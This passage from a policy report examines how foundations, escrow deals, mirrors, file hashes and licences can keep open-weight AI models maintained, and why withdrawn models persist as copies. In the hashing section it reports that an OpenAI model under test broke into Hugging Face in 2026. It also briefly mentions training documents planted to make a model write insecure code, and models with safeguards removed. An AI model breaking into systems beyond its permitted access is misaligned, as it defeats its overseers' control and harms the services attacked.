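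With 20 hospitals, the fees would exceed the cost of maintenance by $200,000, so the developer would want to continue even without the penalty. If it had promised the same work for free, stopping would save it $600,000.

Such a contract protects only the hospitals that sign it, unless they also require the developer to publish every fix under the model's original licence. Other users would then receive the patches for free, and the hospitals that signed would have a reason to enforce the promise. Some hospitals might stop paying and wait for the published patches, so the developer might offer paying customers faster responses and help with installation.

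An outside company could sell support for a model too, but without the training data and code it would take a greater risk than the companies that maintain CentOS. It could promise to investigate each report, add a filter or try further fine-tuning, but it would be unwise to promise to remove every fault from the weights within ten days.

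## Qt and NATS: giving a foundation rights over a company's project

People who use a model for free usually have no contract with its developer, but a foundation can hold one on their behalf. Two software projects have tried versions of this. The foundation for Qt, a toolkit for building programs with windows and menus, has the right to publish the code under a very permissive licence if the company stops releasing free versions. The foundation for NATS, software that carries messages between programs, owns the project's name and controls its web address and code repositories.

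### The Qt agreement

KDE is a volunteer project that makes a Linux desktop and builds its programs with the Qt toolkit. In 1998 the Norwegian company Trolltech owned Qt. If Trolltech had stopped publishing free versions, KDE would have had to maintain an old copy of Qt or rewrite its programs, so KDE and Trolltech created the KDE Free Qt Foundation. KDE announced that if Trolltech dropped the free edition, even because of a takeover or bankruptcy, the latest version would come out under the BSD licence.

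Qt's owner earns money by selling commercial licences to the many companies that want to avoid the conditions of the GPL and LGPL, which normally cover Qt's free edition. If the foundation released a version under a BSD licence, those companies could use that version in their closed products without paying. The foundation's right is therefore a hostage in Williamson's sense, because the company would lose sales by breaking its promise.

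The statutes of the KDE Free Qt Foundation (2013) give KDE two of the four board seats and the company the other two. KDE's votes prevail in a tie. A meeting needs three members, but if fewer attend, those present can call a second meeting on four weeks' notice that needs no quorum. The company's appointees can therefore delay a decision by staying away but cannot block it. Changing the statutes takes three votes, so neither side can do it alone. The company pays any costs that the foundation cannot cover from its own capital.

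The current contract is the KDE Free Qt Foundation's *Software License Agreement* (2015) with The Qt Company. It grants the foundation a "perpetual, irrevocable" licence straight away, and each new free version comes under that licence as soon as the company releases it. The foundation may publish the code and let anyone else use it under BSD, and also under other open-source licences that its board chooses. In exchange, it agrees not to use these rights until one of four things happens:

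1. Twelve months pass without an important release of the free edition, meaning one with bug fixes, better performance and new functions.
2. The company releases a version of Qt and publishes no matching free edition within twelve months.
3. The company makes unreleased Qt code public but does not offer the source under the free licences within twelve months.
4. The board decides unanimously to use the rights.

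The foundation must then give at least three months' notice, and the failure must still be ongoing when the notice expires. If the last important release came out on 1 January 2027, the foundation could give notice on 1 January 2028 and publish the code under a BSD licence from 1 April. A new free version in March would prevent this and start another twelve months. The company could therefore protect its commercial business with one substantial free release every fourteen months.

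Other clauses make the agreement harder to evade. The free edition must include everything in the paid one. If the company moves a function into a separate library, the agreement also covers that library. The company accepts that money would not make up for a breach, which helps the foundation if it asks a court to order the company to comply. People who relied on Redis's blog post could at most have hoped for compensation.

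Except where the agreement expressly requires it, the company has "no duty at any time" to debug or maintain the free edition. The first condition gives the company a reason to keep improving Qt, but no user can demand a fix for a particular fault. The company can also end the agreement if KDE stops using Qt or goes two years without an open-source release of its main software.

### Changes of owner

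Nokia acquired Trolltech in 2008 and sold Qt to Digia in 2012. Digia later transferred it to The Qt Company, now called Qt Group. Two months before the 2012 sale, KDE (2012) said publicly that the foundation's terms would bind any buyer. According to KDE's published history, Digia signed a letter accepting the terms on 17 September and a full agreement the following April. The Qt Company signed its own letter in March 2015 and a full agreement that December.

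Under the 2015 agreement, the company may not transfer the copyrights in a way that would prevent it from honouring the agreement unless the new owner signs first. The foundation already has the licence for published versions, so it does not need the buyer's cooperation for those. KDE also states that the agreements would survive a bankruptcy. This seems more likely for the licence than for the obligation to keep publishing, since a bankrupt company may have nobody left to prepare a release.

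### The twelve-month delay

In January 2020, The Qt Company announced in *Qt offering changes 2020* (2020) that it would reserve long-term support for paying customers, starting with version 5.15. Everyone else would get updates to 5.15 only until the next version came out, and would then have to upgrade.

In April, Olaf Schmidt-Wischhöfer, one of KDE's two representatives on the foundation's board, reported a much broader plan in *Qt, Open Source and corona* (2020). He wrote that the company had told KDE that the pandemic was increasing the pressure to raise revenue quickly. According to him, the company was thinking of restricting all releases to paying customers for the first twelve months, and would reconsider only if KDE made concessions elsewhere. The Qt Company responded in *Qt and Open Source* that the online discussions did "not reflect the views or plans of The Qt Company."

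The agreement would have allowed the plan, since the foundation can act only after twelve months without a matching free version. *QT, KDE and Corona (maybe)*, a comment by ifrOSS, a legal institute that specialises in open source, interprets the agreement the same way. KDE had spent two years trying to negotiate a requirement for immediate free releases, partly to get security fixes sooner, but it could not change the contract without the company's consent. The maintainer of a web browser built on Qt wrote on Qt's mailing list, in a message also titled *Qt and Open Source*, that a year's delay in security updates would be unacceptable because the browser has to open untrusted pages.

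The company did not carry out the broader plan. The agreement may have had little to do with that, since Schmidt-Wischhöfer wrote that the company knew a general delay would in practice end outside contributions. The company did make the January change. *Commercial-only LTS phase starts* (Turunen, 2021) confirmed that version 5.15.2 would stay available to everyone and that later patch releases would be for paying customers only.

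In March 2022, the company published the free edition of version 5.15.3 one day less than a year after the paid release, according to Phoronix's *Commercial-Only Qt 5.15.3 LTS Now Released As Open-Source*. Phoronix's *Qt 5.15.6 LTS Open-Source Version Released* reports that it again left one day to spare with 5.15.6. This is good evidence that the company took the agreement seriously. It also shows the danger of a generous time limit, because the company waited almost as long as the agreement allowed.

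Instead of waiting, KDE's volunteers began collecting fixes for security faults, crashes and other defects in 5.15, according to the KDE Community Wiki's *Qt5PatchCollection*. Most came from the public code of newer versions, because the company had started putting every fix there first. The licence allowed KDE to copy them into the old version, which Debian could not do with MongoDB's newer fixes. The agreement kept the code free, but volunteers had to do the maintenance.

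The foundation is small. In a report to its 2025 conference, KDE (2025) listed regaining access to the foundation's bank account among the year's achievements. It was also collecting ideas for an updated agreement and considering when to change the contract to name Wayland instead of the older Linux display system it succeeds. That change needs signatures from three of the four board members, so KDE's casting vote is not enough. A foundation can manage with few resources if enforcing its rights takes only a letter and an upload, but someone still has to track the deadlines and send the letter.

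### NATS

Derek Collison created NATS and runs Synadia, the company that does most of the work on it. Synadia contributed the project to the Cloud Native Computing Foundation (CNCF), part of the Linux Foundation, and the CNCF accepted it in March 2018. NATS users include AT&T, Walmart and Volvo, according to The Stack's *We want it back*.

CNCF's charter requires every project to transfer its trademarks to the Linux Foundation. CNCF's *Protecting NATS and the integrity of open source* (2025) recounts that Synadia's chief executive promised this transfer in writing. Major League Baseball then objected to the name because of the Washington Nationals, which delayed the transfer. CNCF paid for legal help with that dispute and reimbursed Synadia $10,000 for its registration costs, but Synadia never completed the transfer. CNCF already controlled the domain nats.io and the code repositories.

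On 27 March 2025, a lawyer for Synadia demanded both and set a deadline of 10 April, according to heise's *Is a split imminent?*. Synadia wanted to leave CNCF and put the NATS server under the Business Source License, which HashiCorp had chosen for Terraform. The lawyer argued that NATS had failed to grow as a CNCF project, since Synadia had made almost all the progress itself.

Collison (2025), in *Looking Ahead with Clarity and Purpose for NATS.io*, wrote that Synadia and its predecessor had funded about 97% of contributions to the server. The top contributor who had never worked for either company ranked 22nd. CNCF replied that more than 700 other organisations had contributed to the project. Both figures can be true if most of those organisations contributed very little or worked on parts other than the server. Collison also denied planning to relicense everything and promised that a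 version of the server would always stay under Apache 2.0.

CNCF refused to hand anything over. It told Synadia that the company could stop contributing or start a fork under a new name, but could not take the existing project with it. CNCF also asked the US trademark office to cancel Synadia's registrations and called for new maintainers.

The dispute was settled without a court ruling. Within days of CNCF making it public, Collison said in an interview that Synadia would give up the trademark because "the damage to the ecosystem and the ugliness is not worth it" (Runtime, *How Synadia's attempt to exit the CNCF by holding a trademark hostage*). Under the settlement, which CNCF (2025) announced on 1 May, Synadia agreed to assign both trademark registrations to the Linux Foundation, CNCF kept the domain and repositories, and NATS stayed under Apache 2.0. If Synadia makes a closed version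 of the server, it has to use a different name.

CNCF already controlled the domain and the repositories, so Synadia would have had to win a lawsuit to get them. The trademark was the one important asset that CNCF had left with the company, and Synadia based its claim to the domain and repositories on it. A foundation should therefore complete every transfer before it accepts a project, even if this delays the announcement.

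### What CNCF could not prevent

Because CNCF controlled the name and repositories, it could stop Synadia from sending existing users to a restricted version that looked like the original. But Apache 2.0 permits restricted versions, so CNCF could not stop Synadia from making one. Grafana, another software company, had already forked the CNCF project Cortex as Mimir, while others continued to maintain Cortex.

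CNCF also could not make Synadia's engineers stay. If they had left, CNCF would have kept a well-known name and code that few other people knew well. Valkey and OpenTofu started with several companies willing to pay for the work, whereas CNCF was still looking for maintainers when it settled with Synadia. Synadia's agreement to continue was probably worth more to users than the trademark.

Synadia has continued to support NATS so far. In *Synadia and the NATS project*, Collison (2025) explained that feedback from customers and partners had persuaded the company to keep supporting it under Apache 2.0, with a new version every six months. Synadia's *NATS Monthly* (2026) announced version 2.14 in May 2026.

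### WordPress and the founder's foundation

A foundation protects users only if it will act against the founding company. WordPress, a free program for building websites, has a foundation whose independence is in dispute. Automattic, a company that sells WordPress services, transferred the WordPress trademark to the WordPress Foundation in 2010. Matt Mullenweg, who co-founded WordPress, runs Automattic and is a director of the foundation.

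In September 2024, Automattic asked WP Engine, a competing hosting company, for 8% of its revenue, according to Sprogis in *WP Engine Says Automattic Never Transferred the WordPress Trademark to Its Nonprofit*. WP Engine refused. On 25 September, WordPress.org, the site that distributes add-ons for WordPress, blocked the company and cut off automatic updates for thousands of its customers. WP Engine sued, and in December 2024 a judge ordered Automattic to end the block while the case continued, TechSpot reported.

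WP Engine now alleges that the 2010 transfer was only for show, because Automattic received a permanent, royalty-free licence to the trademark in return. Automattic denies this. Sprogis found that the public record shows the transfer but no such licence. The Blog Herald's *The people arguing about WordPress went quiet in 2026* describes Automattic's licence as exclusive for commercial use. It also describes WordPress.org as Mullenweg's personal project, with no oversight board and no way to appeal.

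The foundation later joined Automattic in counterclaims accusing WP Engine of misusing the trademark, according to 365i (2025). Outsiders cannot easily tell whose interests the foundation is protecting. Joining the counterclaims does not prove that Automattic controls the foundation, since any trademark owner might object to a confusing name. The case is ongoing. *Automattic & Matt Mullenweg Fail To Dismiss WP Engine Antitrust Claims* (Montti, 2026) reports that WP Engine's antitrust claims survived an attempt to dismiss them in September 2026, although Automattic won on seven other points.

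| Project | What the foundation holds | Who runs the main download site | The founding company's influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qt | A licence to publish the code if the company stops | Qt Group | Two of four board seats, but KDE wins ties |
| NATS | Name, domain and repositories | CNCF | One of more than 800 CNCF members |
| WordPress | Trademark | Mullenweg | Its chief executive is a director of the foundation |

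Users were most exposed in the WordPress case because the foundation did not control the site that delivered updates. A model's users would be similarly exposed if a foundation owned the model's name but the developer kept the account from which everyone downloads the weights.

### Holding a model's name and repository

A developer could copy the NATS design by giving a foundation the model's name and the account that distributes it. The developer could then no longer delete the files, replace them with a version under stricter terms, or remove the model card. Users would also have one trusted place to compare their copies with the original.

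This design would protect a model less than it protected NATS. A new version of NATS builds on the old code, so Synadia would have had to give up a familiar name to continue the same program on its own terms. An AI developer can train its next model from scratch and give it a new name anyway. The developer would also hesitate to hand over a brand that covers all its models, including those it sells.

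### A deposit agreement for weights and test records

The Qt design can cover things that the developer has never published. Under an escrow agreement, an outside body holds something valuable and may release it only under agreed conditions. A version for a model could read:

1. With each release and patch, the developer deposits with the foundation the weights, the code for running them, and the test sets, test code, logs and reports behind its safety claims. It also deposits any repaired version that it offers only on its own servers.
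2. The developer hereby grants the foundation an irrevocable licence to copy, change and publish the deposit, and to let anyone else do so under Apache 2.0.
3. The foundation will not publish the deposit unless the developer misses a deposit, removes the public weights for 30 days, leaves a serious fault without a published fix for 60 days after an independent tester confirms it, or stops maintaining the model.
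4. The foundation must give 30 days' notice. The developer can prevent publication by correcting the failure in that time, but a third notice within two years takes effect regardless.
5. The foundation may withhold material that would be dangerous or unlawful to publish, and may show it to qualified testers instead.
6. The developer will not transfer its rights in the model to anyone who has not signed this agreement.

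As with Qt, the second clause grants the licence at the start, so the foundation does not need a signature from a developer that has closed or changed its mind. The time limits are shorter because a year is too long to wait if a model recommends dangerous doses. Counting notices stops the developer from waiting for each warning and then doing just enough to avoid publication.

The foundation could enforce much of this without going to court, because it would already have the files and the developer would have to sue to prevent publication. Holding a copy is especially useful for weights, since a licence may have little force if copyright does not protect them, but the copy is useful either way. The foundation should check each deposit by loading the model and reproducing some of the published test results. Otherwise, an incomplete deposit might go unnoticed until someone needed it.

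Publishing the test records would help people with derived models, who could rerun the developer's safety tests after fine-tuning. Some records would need care, because logs can contain personal information and a test set about biological weapons might help people trying to make them. The published questions could also end up in the training data of later models, which would then score well without being any safer.

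### Whether the threat would work

A BSD release would cost The Qt Company sales, but a developer that already offers its weights under Apache 2.0 loses nothing if a foundation publishes the same file again. The threat of release can deter a developer only if the deposit contains something it sells or wants to keep private, such as an improved version it keeps on its own servers.

The small developer would save $600,000 a year by abandoning its patches. If publishing its hosted version would cost it $1 million in sales, and there is an 80% chance the foundation would act, the expected loss is $800,000, so the developer keeps patching. If customers have already moved to a newer product and publication would cost only $100,000, the expected loss falls to $80,000 and the developer stops. Users would then receive the hosted version and its repairs, but nobody would be obliged to make further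 repairs.

Many developers would refuse to deposit a model they sell. A second copy gives thieves another target, and the foundation might protect it less well than the developer. A developer could deposit only the safety patches and the data used to make them. That would reduce the risk of theft, but it would also reduce the penalty for stopping.

### Training data, computing and staff

Even with a complete deposit of weights and test records, the foundation could not repeat the training. The developer could add the training data, but often does not own all of it. A foundation that published copyrighted books or private messages could face lawsuits. It might keep the data private and let approved engineers search it for problems, such as documents planted to make a model write insecure code. They could then remove those documents, but would still have to pay for the computing to retrain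 the model.

The foundation would also need people to write repairs for an abandoned model. KDE's volunteers copied theirs from a newer version of Qt, but the model would have no newer version to copy from. CNCF spent more than $90,000 on two security audits of NATS over seven years. That amount might pay for some independent testing of a model, but would cover less than two months of the $600,000-a-year maintenance.

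A developer could deposit money as well as files. If it promised two years of patches, it could give the foundation $1.2 million on release day and get $600,000 back after each year of satisfactory work. If it stopped after the first year, the foundation would keep the remaining $600,000 and hire other engineers. If the foundation could spend the money only on repairing that model, it would be less tempted to declare a breach just to collect it. The deposit would give the developer a reason to keep its promise even if the model no longer earned anything, but a small company might be unable to spare $1.2 million when it releases a free model.

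## Stable Diffusion 1.5, WizardLM-2 and VibeVoice: weights withdrawn after release

The KDE Free Qt Foundation needed a contract to secure the right to republish Qt, but anyone can make a complete copy of open weights on release day, usually under a licence that lets them share it. Since 2024, Microsoft and the AI company Runway have taken down several models that people were already using, and other people's copies have remained available.

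### WizardLM-2

On 15 April 2024, researchers at Microsoft Research Asia released WizardLM-2, a family of language models, and Microsoft deleted it within hours. The company's Deployment Safety Board must approve every model before publication and tests whether it can do harmful things, such as produce violent content, according to Slashdot's *Microsoft Takes Down AI Model Published by Beijing-Based Researchers*. In a post quoted by Android Authority, the team apologised and said it had not released a model for months, did not know the new process, and had "accidentally missed" the required toxicity test.

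Several people downloaded WizardLM-2 and uploaded it again within a few hours, according to 404 Media's *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn’t Get a Safety Test*. Microsoft had released the largest version under Apache 2.0, which allows redistribution. LLM Reference's *WizardLM-2 70B* lists the 70B version under Meta's more restrictive Llama 2 licence.

OctoAI, a commercial host, kept its copy running and published its own results in *Toxicity test results for WizardLM-2 8x22B*. Outsiders could therefore run the missing test, but they could not show that the model would have passed Microsoft's. Microsoft does not appear to have released the weights again. OctoAI closed its service later that year, after Nvidia bought the company, but copies remained on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models.

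### Stable Diffusion 1.5

Runway released the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5 in October 2022. Stability AI, which had paid for the computing, immediately asked Hugging Face to take it down. In the thread *Legal issue(s)*, Hugging Face marked the rights as disputed and asked both companies to explain themselves in public. Stability AI dropped its request, and the model stayed up for 22 months.

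In December 2023, Stanford researcher David Thiel reported that a large index of web images used to train Stable Diffusion 1.5 contained links to child sexual abuse images. The index's owner removed it immediately and published a cleaned version eight months later. Thiel then called for the withdrawal of the "tainted models" that could still produce such images, according to ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say*.

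Runway deleted Stable Diffusion 1.5 from Hugging Face on 29 August 2024, days after a researcher had asked why it was still available. The company told ABC News in a statement that this was a "planned deprecation" of research work that nobody was maintaining. The file list on Runway's *stable-diffusion-v1-5* page showed that the files were almost two years old. But IEEE Spectrum's *Was an AI Image Generator Taken Down for Making Child Porn?* (2024) reports over six million downloads in the previous month. Its authors thought their own questions had prompted the removal, and the timing supports them.

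Civitai, another model-sharing site, kept the model and told IEEE Spectrum it would remove it only if there was evidence of misuse. Within about ten days, a community account put a copy back on Hugging Face. By November 2025, the account's page, *SD v1.5*, showed 2.36 million downloads of the copy, a figure that normally covers the previous month.

### VibeVoice

On 25 August 2025, Microsoft released VibeVoice, which turns a script into up to 90 minutes of speech in as many as four voices. It released a larger version a day later, then deleted that version's weights and the code on 4 September. Microsoft's *VibeVoice* (2025) attributes the deletion to people using the tool "in ways inconsistent with the stated intent", but does not describe what they did. The documentation had warned about fake audio for impersonation and fraud, but VibeVoice's MIT licence does not restrict how people use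 the model.

A volunteer's backup of the code, PyPI's *VibeVoice* (2025), preserves the first version of Microsoft's notice. In it, Microsoft wrote that it had disabled the repository "until we are confident that out-of-scope use is no longer possible." Microsoft could never have met that condition, because people already had copies. In the later notice, Microsoft says only that it removed the code. Microsoft left the smaller version's weights online, and its page still linked to them in May 2026. The larger version's weights are back on Hugging Face in a converted format, which Bezzam contributed as *VibeVoice-7B-hf (Transformers-compatible version)*.

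### Mage-Flow and Lens

Microsoft withdrew two image generators in 2026, apparently without explaining either withdrawal. It published Mage-Flow on 22 July under the MIT licence, according to Microsoft's *Mage*, and described it as suitable only for research. Daily News' *Microsoft Removes Mage-Flow Models from Hugging Face* reported that the official pages returned errors about a week later. Converted versions stayed available, and a user re-uploaded the original files (M-vdBerg, in *Mage-Flow*).

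The other model, Lens, was also under the MIT licence, according to The Decoder's *Microsoft Research's Lens proves detailed captions matter more than raw scale*. Microsoft's *Lens* page was still up on 30 May but was gone by early July. The software project SceneWorks then assembled its own copy of the model (SceneWorks' *Lens (base)*).

| Model | Licence | How long the official weights were up | Reason given |
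|---|---|---|---|
| WizardLM-2 8x22B | Apache 2.0 | Hours | Missed toxicity test |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | CreativeML OpenRAIL-M | 22 months | Planned end of unmaintained models |
| VibeVoice, larger version | MIT | 9 days | Use outside the stated intent |
| Mage-Flow | MIT | About a week | None found |
| Lens | MIT | Weeks | None found |

### What disappeared with the official pages

Deleting a Hugging Face repository also deletes its discussions. Stable Diffusion 1.5 had 214 threads, including the one about the rights dispute. On the Mage-Flow page, a user had started a thread called *Content filter is utterly broken*. Someone deciding whether to use a copy would want to read such complaints and any replies from the developer. Web archives may hold a few of these pages, but a particular thread may not be among them.

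Not all model cards survived intact. M-vdBerg kept Microsoft's original card for Mage-Flow as a separate file and repeated the warning that the model was for research only. *Stable Diffusion v1-5 Model Card*, in flishh's copy of Stable Diffusion 1.5, is an edited card with the changes marked. Technical reports survived better because the researchers had published them on other sites.

The licence terms can also become unclear. Lens includes a component from another company, Black Forest Labs. SceneWorks lists the component under that company's FLUX.2-dev licence, while *Microsoft Lens*, a copy repackaged by the software group Comfy-Org, gives the licence as Apache 2.0. A user can ask Black Forest Labs which licence is right, but can no longer check what Microsoft wrote.

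Derived models and old programs also break if they fetch the original by its address. One user could not train a model because the Stable Diffusion page, where they expected to accept the licence, no longer existed (aki0327, in *[License Agreement Error] runwayml/stable-diffusion-v1-5 returns 404*). Another user sent them to the community copy, but people who take a replacement from a stranger need a way to check whether it is the same file.

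### Checking a copy with a file hash

A hash is a short code that a program calculates from every byte of a file. The most common method, SHA-256, produces 64 characters whether the file holds one word or a whole model. The hash of "hello" begins 2cf24dba, and that of "Hello" begins 185f8db3. Changing one number in a model also produces a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make a different file with the same hash.

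Checking a mirror, meaning a copy on another site, takes three steps:

1. Find the hash of the developer's file in a source that the mirror's owner does not control.
2. Download the mirror's file and calculate its hash, which takes one command on most computers.
3. Compare all 64 characters. If they match, the files are identical, whoever hosted them.

After a withdrawal, the original file's hash is difficult to obtain. Hugging Face displays the hash of each large file, but only until the developer deletes the page. *Stable Diffusion v1.5*, by ZXC172, reproduces a note from Comfy-Org's archive that describes one file as the "exact original hash-identical model" Runway had uploaded. To check that claim, anyone who didn't record Runway's hash before August 2024 has to find an independent record of it or else trust Comfy-Org.

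M-vdBerg supplied a list of hashes for Mage-Flow. Users can check files against it to detect a damaged download or a later substitution, but because M-vdBerg made the list, it cannot prove that the files originally matched Microsoft's. The mirror's description still has placeholder text in place of the revision, the code identifying the exact state of the official repository. Without the revision, the description doesn't identify which version was copied, and developers edit their repositories after release. Microsoft's page for a related model, *Mage-Flow-Base*, lists 21 changes in its first week, at least one of them only to the documentation.

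SceneWorks compared its Lens weights number by number with Comfy-Org's copy because the original was no longer available. Comfy-Org's copy shows no sign of a fault, but if it had one, SceneWorks' copy would have the same fault and the comparison would not detect it.

Converting a model changes its hash even if the conversion is harmless. Bezzam's version of VibeVoice will not match Microsoft's hash, and a compressed copy of any model will not match the original's. A careful user has to verify the original file and then repeat the conversion.

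Software that uses a model can keep the hash too. ferrotorch's *sd-v1-5-unet* gives the hash of its copy of Stable Diffusion's main component, and the ferrotorch library stores the same hash in its source code. Somebody who replaced the file on Hugging Face would have to change the library as well. This helps because hosts get hacked. CBS News' *CEO of AI firm Hugging Face calls last month's hack by OpenAI* (2026) describes how an OpenAI model under test broke into Hugging Face in July 2026.

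The developer could prevent most of these problems by publishing the hashes in several places on release day and signing the list. Only the holder of a private key can produce a digital signature, but anyone with the matching public key can check it. Users can therefore trust a signed list even when it comes from a mirror, provided they got the public key from a reliable source. A matching hash shows only that a copy is identical to the original release, so the copy has all the original's faults, including any that the developer later fixed.

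### Where to keep a durable copy

The owner of an ordinary Hugging Face repository can delete it at any time. If the owner has requested a DOI, the permanent identifier that academic journals use for articles, they must ask Hugging Face's support staff before deleting the repository, renaming it or making it private. A DOI is therefore an easy way for a developer to make a promise of continued hosting more believable. But Hugging Face can approve these changes, and can also remove a model that breaks its rules.

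Research archives promise to keep files for longer. Zenodo, which CERN runs, promises to keep them for as long as the archive exists, and ties that to the lifetime of CERN, whose experimental programme extends at least 20 years ahead. Its standard limit is 50 gigabytes per record, so Mage-Flow-Base, at 17.5 gigabytes, would fit, but DeepSeek v3, at about 1.3 terabytes, would need 26 records or a special arrangement. Model cards, test results and lists of hashes tend to be missing from mirrors, but they are usually small enough for any archive.

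Keeping a model on several sites is safer than keeping it on one if the sites decide independently whether to host it. If each of three independent sites has a 20% chance of dropping the model within five years, the chance of losing all three copies is 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.8%. If all three copies are on Hugging Face, where most of the copies described above are hosted, one policy change could remove them together. In September 2026, Nvidia agreed to buy Hugging Face for $12.93 billion (Taha, 2026, *Nvidia to buy Hugging Face in $12.93 billion deal*). Nvidia has said it will keep the platform open, which is another promise about future conduct.

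Developers can also use BitTorrent, which lets downloaders pass pieces of a file to one another and checks each piece against a hash. Mistral AI first published Mixtral 8x22B this way, and Microsoft's team made the largest WizardLM-2 from that model. No single host can remove the file, but it becomes unavailable if nobody with a complete copy stays online.

A company that depends on a model should also keep its own copy, along with the licence, model card, hashes and test records. Even 1.3 terabytes fits on an ordinary disk drive. None of the five withdrawals could affect a company that had done this, even without a promise from Microsoft or Runway.

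### When the withdrawal is justified

Copying also keeps harmful models available after their developers withdraw them. In *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, Zhang (2026) lists as basic properties of open weights that developers cannot rescind access or monitor or moderate use. Zhang therefore argues that developers should work out who might misuse a model, and with what skills and money, before they release it.

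The IEEE Spectrum article asked hosts to remove models trained on child abuse images and not to host them again unless they were rebuilt without those images. The community copy of Stable Diffusion 1.5 went up on Hugging Face anyway. Its 2.36 million downloads were about 60% below the official copy's figure from August 2024, but the model was 15 months older at the later count and was also available elsewhere. The removal may have reduced use, though these numbers cannot show by how much.

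In 2025, under pressure from payment processors, Civitai announced that it would ban models made to imitate real people, which users had used to create pornography without those people's consent. Users organised to save the models during the notice period and moved more than 5,000 of them to Hugging Face, according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*. Advance warning is fair to people who depend on a model, but it also gives everyone else time to copy it.

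Hosts are inconsistent in removing models to deter casual misuse. *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reported in November 2026 that Hugging Face had removed one model marketed for cyberattacks. In July, it had been hosting more than 6,500 models labelled as having had their safeguards removed. A host could automatically block any file whose hash matches a withdrawn model, but an uploader could evade the block by changing a single weight.

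Some licences require users to stop using a withdrawn version, but MIT and Apache 2.0 contain no such term for a developer to invoke. M-vdBerg offers, as a courtesy, to take down the Mage-Flow mirror if a rights holder asks, but this would not remove copies people had already downloaded.

Model hosts could copy how Zenodo handles withdrawals. Zenodo removes the file but leaves a page at the same address giving the reason, and the DOI still works. If Runway had done this, people with derived models would have learned about the training data from the page where they used to download the weights, instead of getting an error message. The page could also have kept the test results and discussion threads without offering the model to anyone new.

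Developers have the most control over a model before they release its weights. Microsoft already had a rule that would have stopped the release of WizardLM-2, but its researchers missed it. A developer that still has doubts after testing can first offer a model only through its own servers, so that it can still withdraw the model.

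## OpenRAIL-M, Gemma and Stable Diffusion 3: licences that control use after download

When Runway deleted Stable Diffusion 1.5, people who had downloaded it kept working copies, but its licence still prohibited certain uses and included an instruction to keep up with new versions. The Apache 2.0 and MIT licences give developers no such control. Developers who want this control usually hope to prevent harm or reserve commercial use for paying customers.

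*New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence to AI Model Behavioral Use* (McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues, 2025) examined 1.7 million models on Hugging Face, of which almost 650,000 had a licence. Of the licensed models, 12.1% had a licence that restricts how they may be used, and 61.5% had an ordinary open-source licence. Users of a restricted model need to know whether the developer can change the terms for a copy they already have, whether anybody would notice a breach, and what the developer could do about it.

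### The duty to use the latest version

CompVis' *CreativeML Open RAIL-M* (2022), the licence for Stable Diffusion 1.5, grants users a "perpetual" and "irrevocable" copyright licence, subject to its other terms. An attachment lists the prohibited uses, such as harassment, medical advice and predicting who will commit a crime. Anyone who passes on the model or a derived model must impose the same restrictions on the next user. Because the licence contains the whole list, the developer cannot add a prohibition to copies it has already released.

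Clause 7 reserves the developer's right to block any use that breaks the licence, "remotely or otherwise", and to update the model electronically. Users must "undertake reasonable efforts to use the latest version of the Model".

A right to restrict a model remotely is worth little if the developer has no way to reach downloaded copies. Model weights are a file with no built-in connection to the developer, and a computer can run them offline. The clause could matter for an app that installs updates automatically, but not for weights stored on a hospital's own machine.

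The duty to update does not need a connection, but it is vague. Runway released Stable Diffusion 1.5, and Stability AI released version 2.0 about a month later. The licence does not specify whether version 2.0 would count as the latest version of the same model, or how much a "reasonable" effort might cost. It also has no general clause ending a user's rights for a breach. Under *Jacobsen*, the developer could sue for copyright infringement only if updating were a condition of the permission. "You shall" reads more like a separate promise, which would leave the developer with a contract claim but no obvious loss to recover.

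In an analysis published by the software company SonarSource, a lawyer called this "in some ways the most radical clause" in the licence and expected many companies to dislike outside control over their running systems even more than the ethical restrictions. The clause also does not settle what happens if a user adds a function to the old model and the new version deliberately blocks it.

According to the RAIL Initiative, which promotes these licences, the BigScience project that produced BLOOM intended the duty only for critical failures, when a new version would correct a fault that might cause harm. But some people thought it could oblige them to pay for every update, even one that made the model worse. A later licence, OpenRAIL++-M, dropped the duty.

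### Gemma and Llama: use policies behind a link

Google included the same duty in the terms for its first Gemma models, released on 21 February 2024. Willison (2024), a programmer who writes about language models, objected that people run their own models partly to avoid updates that break carefully tested prompts. By 1 April Google had removed the duty from its *Gemma Terms of Use* but kept the right to restrict use remotely.

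Google removed the clause from its terms, but this did not change existing copies. Ollama's *gemma:7b*, a version for people who run models on their own computers, still comes with the February terms. Google is unlikely to enforce a duty that it dropped within six weeks, but flawed licence terms are as hard to recall after release as a flawed model.

The Gemma terms prohibit the uses listed in Google's *Gemma Prohibited Use Policy*, which they incorporate through a web address. Google reserves the right in that policy to update the list, although the terms give it no general right to rewrite them for existing users. Google may end the licence of anyone who breaks the terms, and that person must then delete Gemma and every model derived from it.

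Suppose a hospital spends $300,000 fine-tuning Gemma to summarise referral letters, and Google later adds medical uses to its list of prohibited uses. The hospital would then be breaking the new policy without having changed what it does. If the new list applied to the hospital's copy, Google could order the hospital to delete the model.

The hospital would have a reasonable defence. California law governs the terms, and in *Douglas v. U.S. District Court* (2007), a federal appeals court held that a telephone customer had not agreed to new terms that the company had merely posted on its website. The hospital could also cite Google's *Gemma Terms of Use*, which replace earlier agreements "as of the date of acceptance". This suggests that the parties settled their terms on that date. The defence would be weaker if Google had told the hospital about the new policy and the hospital had kept using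 the model. Google often does not know who holds a copy, so it would struggle to tell everyone.

Meta's *Llama 3.2 Community License Agreement* (2024) also incorporates its use policy by linking to it. If a user breaches the agreement, Meta may end the licence, and the user must then delete the model. The agreement does not specify whether Meta can change the policy for people who already have the model. Meta's *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy* (2025) gives the location of its "most recent copy", so Meta evidently expected to revise it.

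Besides setting rules about misuse, the Llama 4 policy denies people and companies based in the European Union the right to use Llama 4's multimodal models, which handle images as well as text. A company that saved only the licence file would miss this restriction. Downstream users should therefore save a dated copy of every policy the licence links to, so that they know what they agreed to and can prove it later.

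Meta provides an email address for reporting violations, but people can only report violations they know about. Someone might notice a prohibited chatbot on a public website, but nobody outside a company can see how its staff use a model on an internal server. McDuff and colleagues call the tools for tracking compliance with these licences "severely lacking". Existing software scanners can help find licensed code in a product but may not reveal how people use the product.

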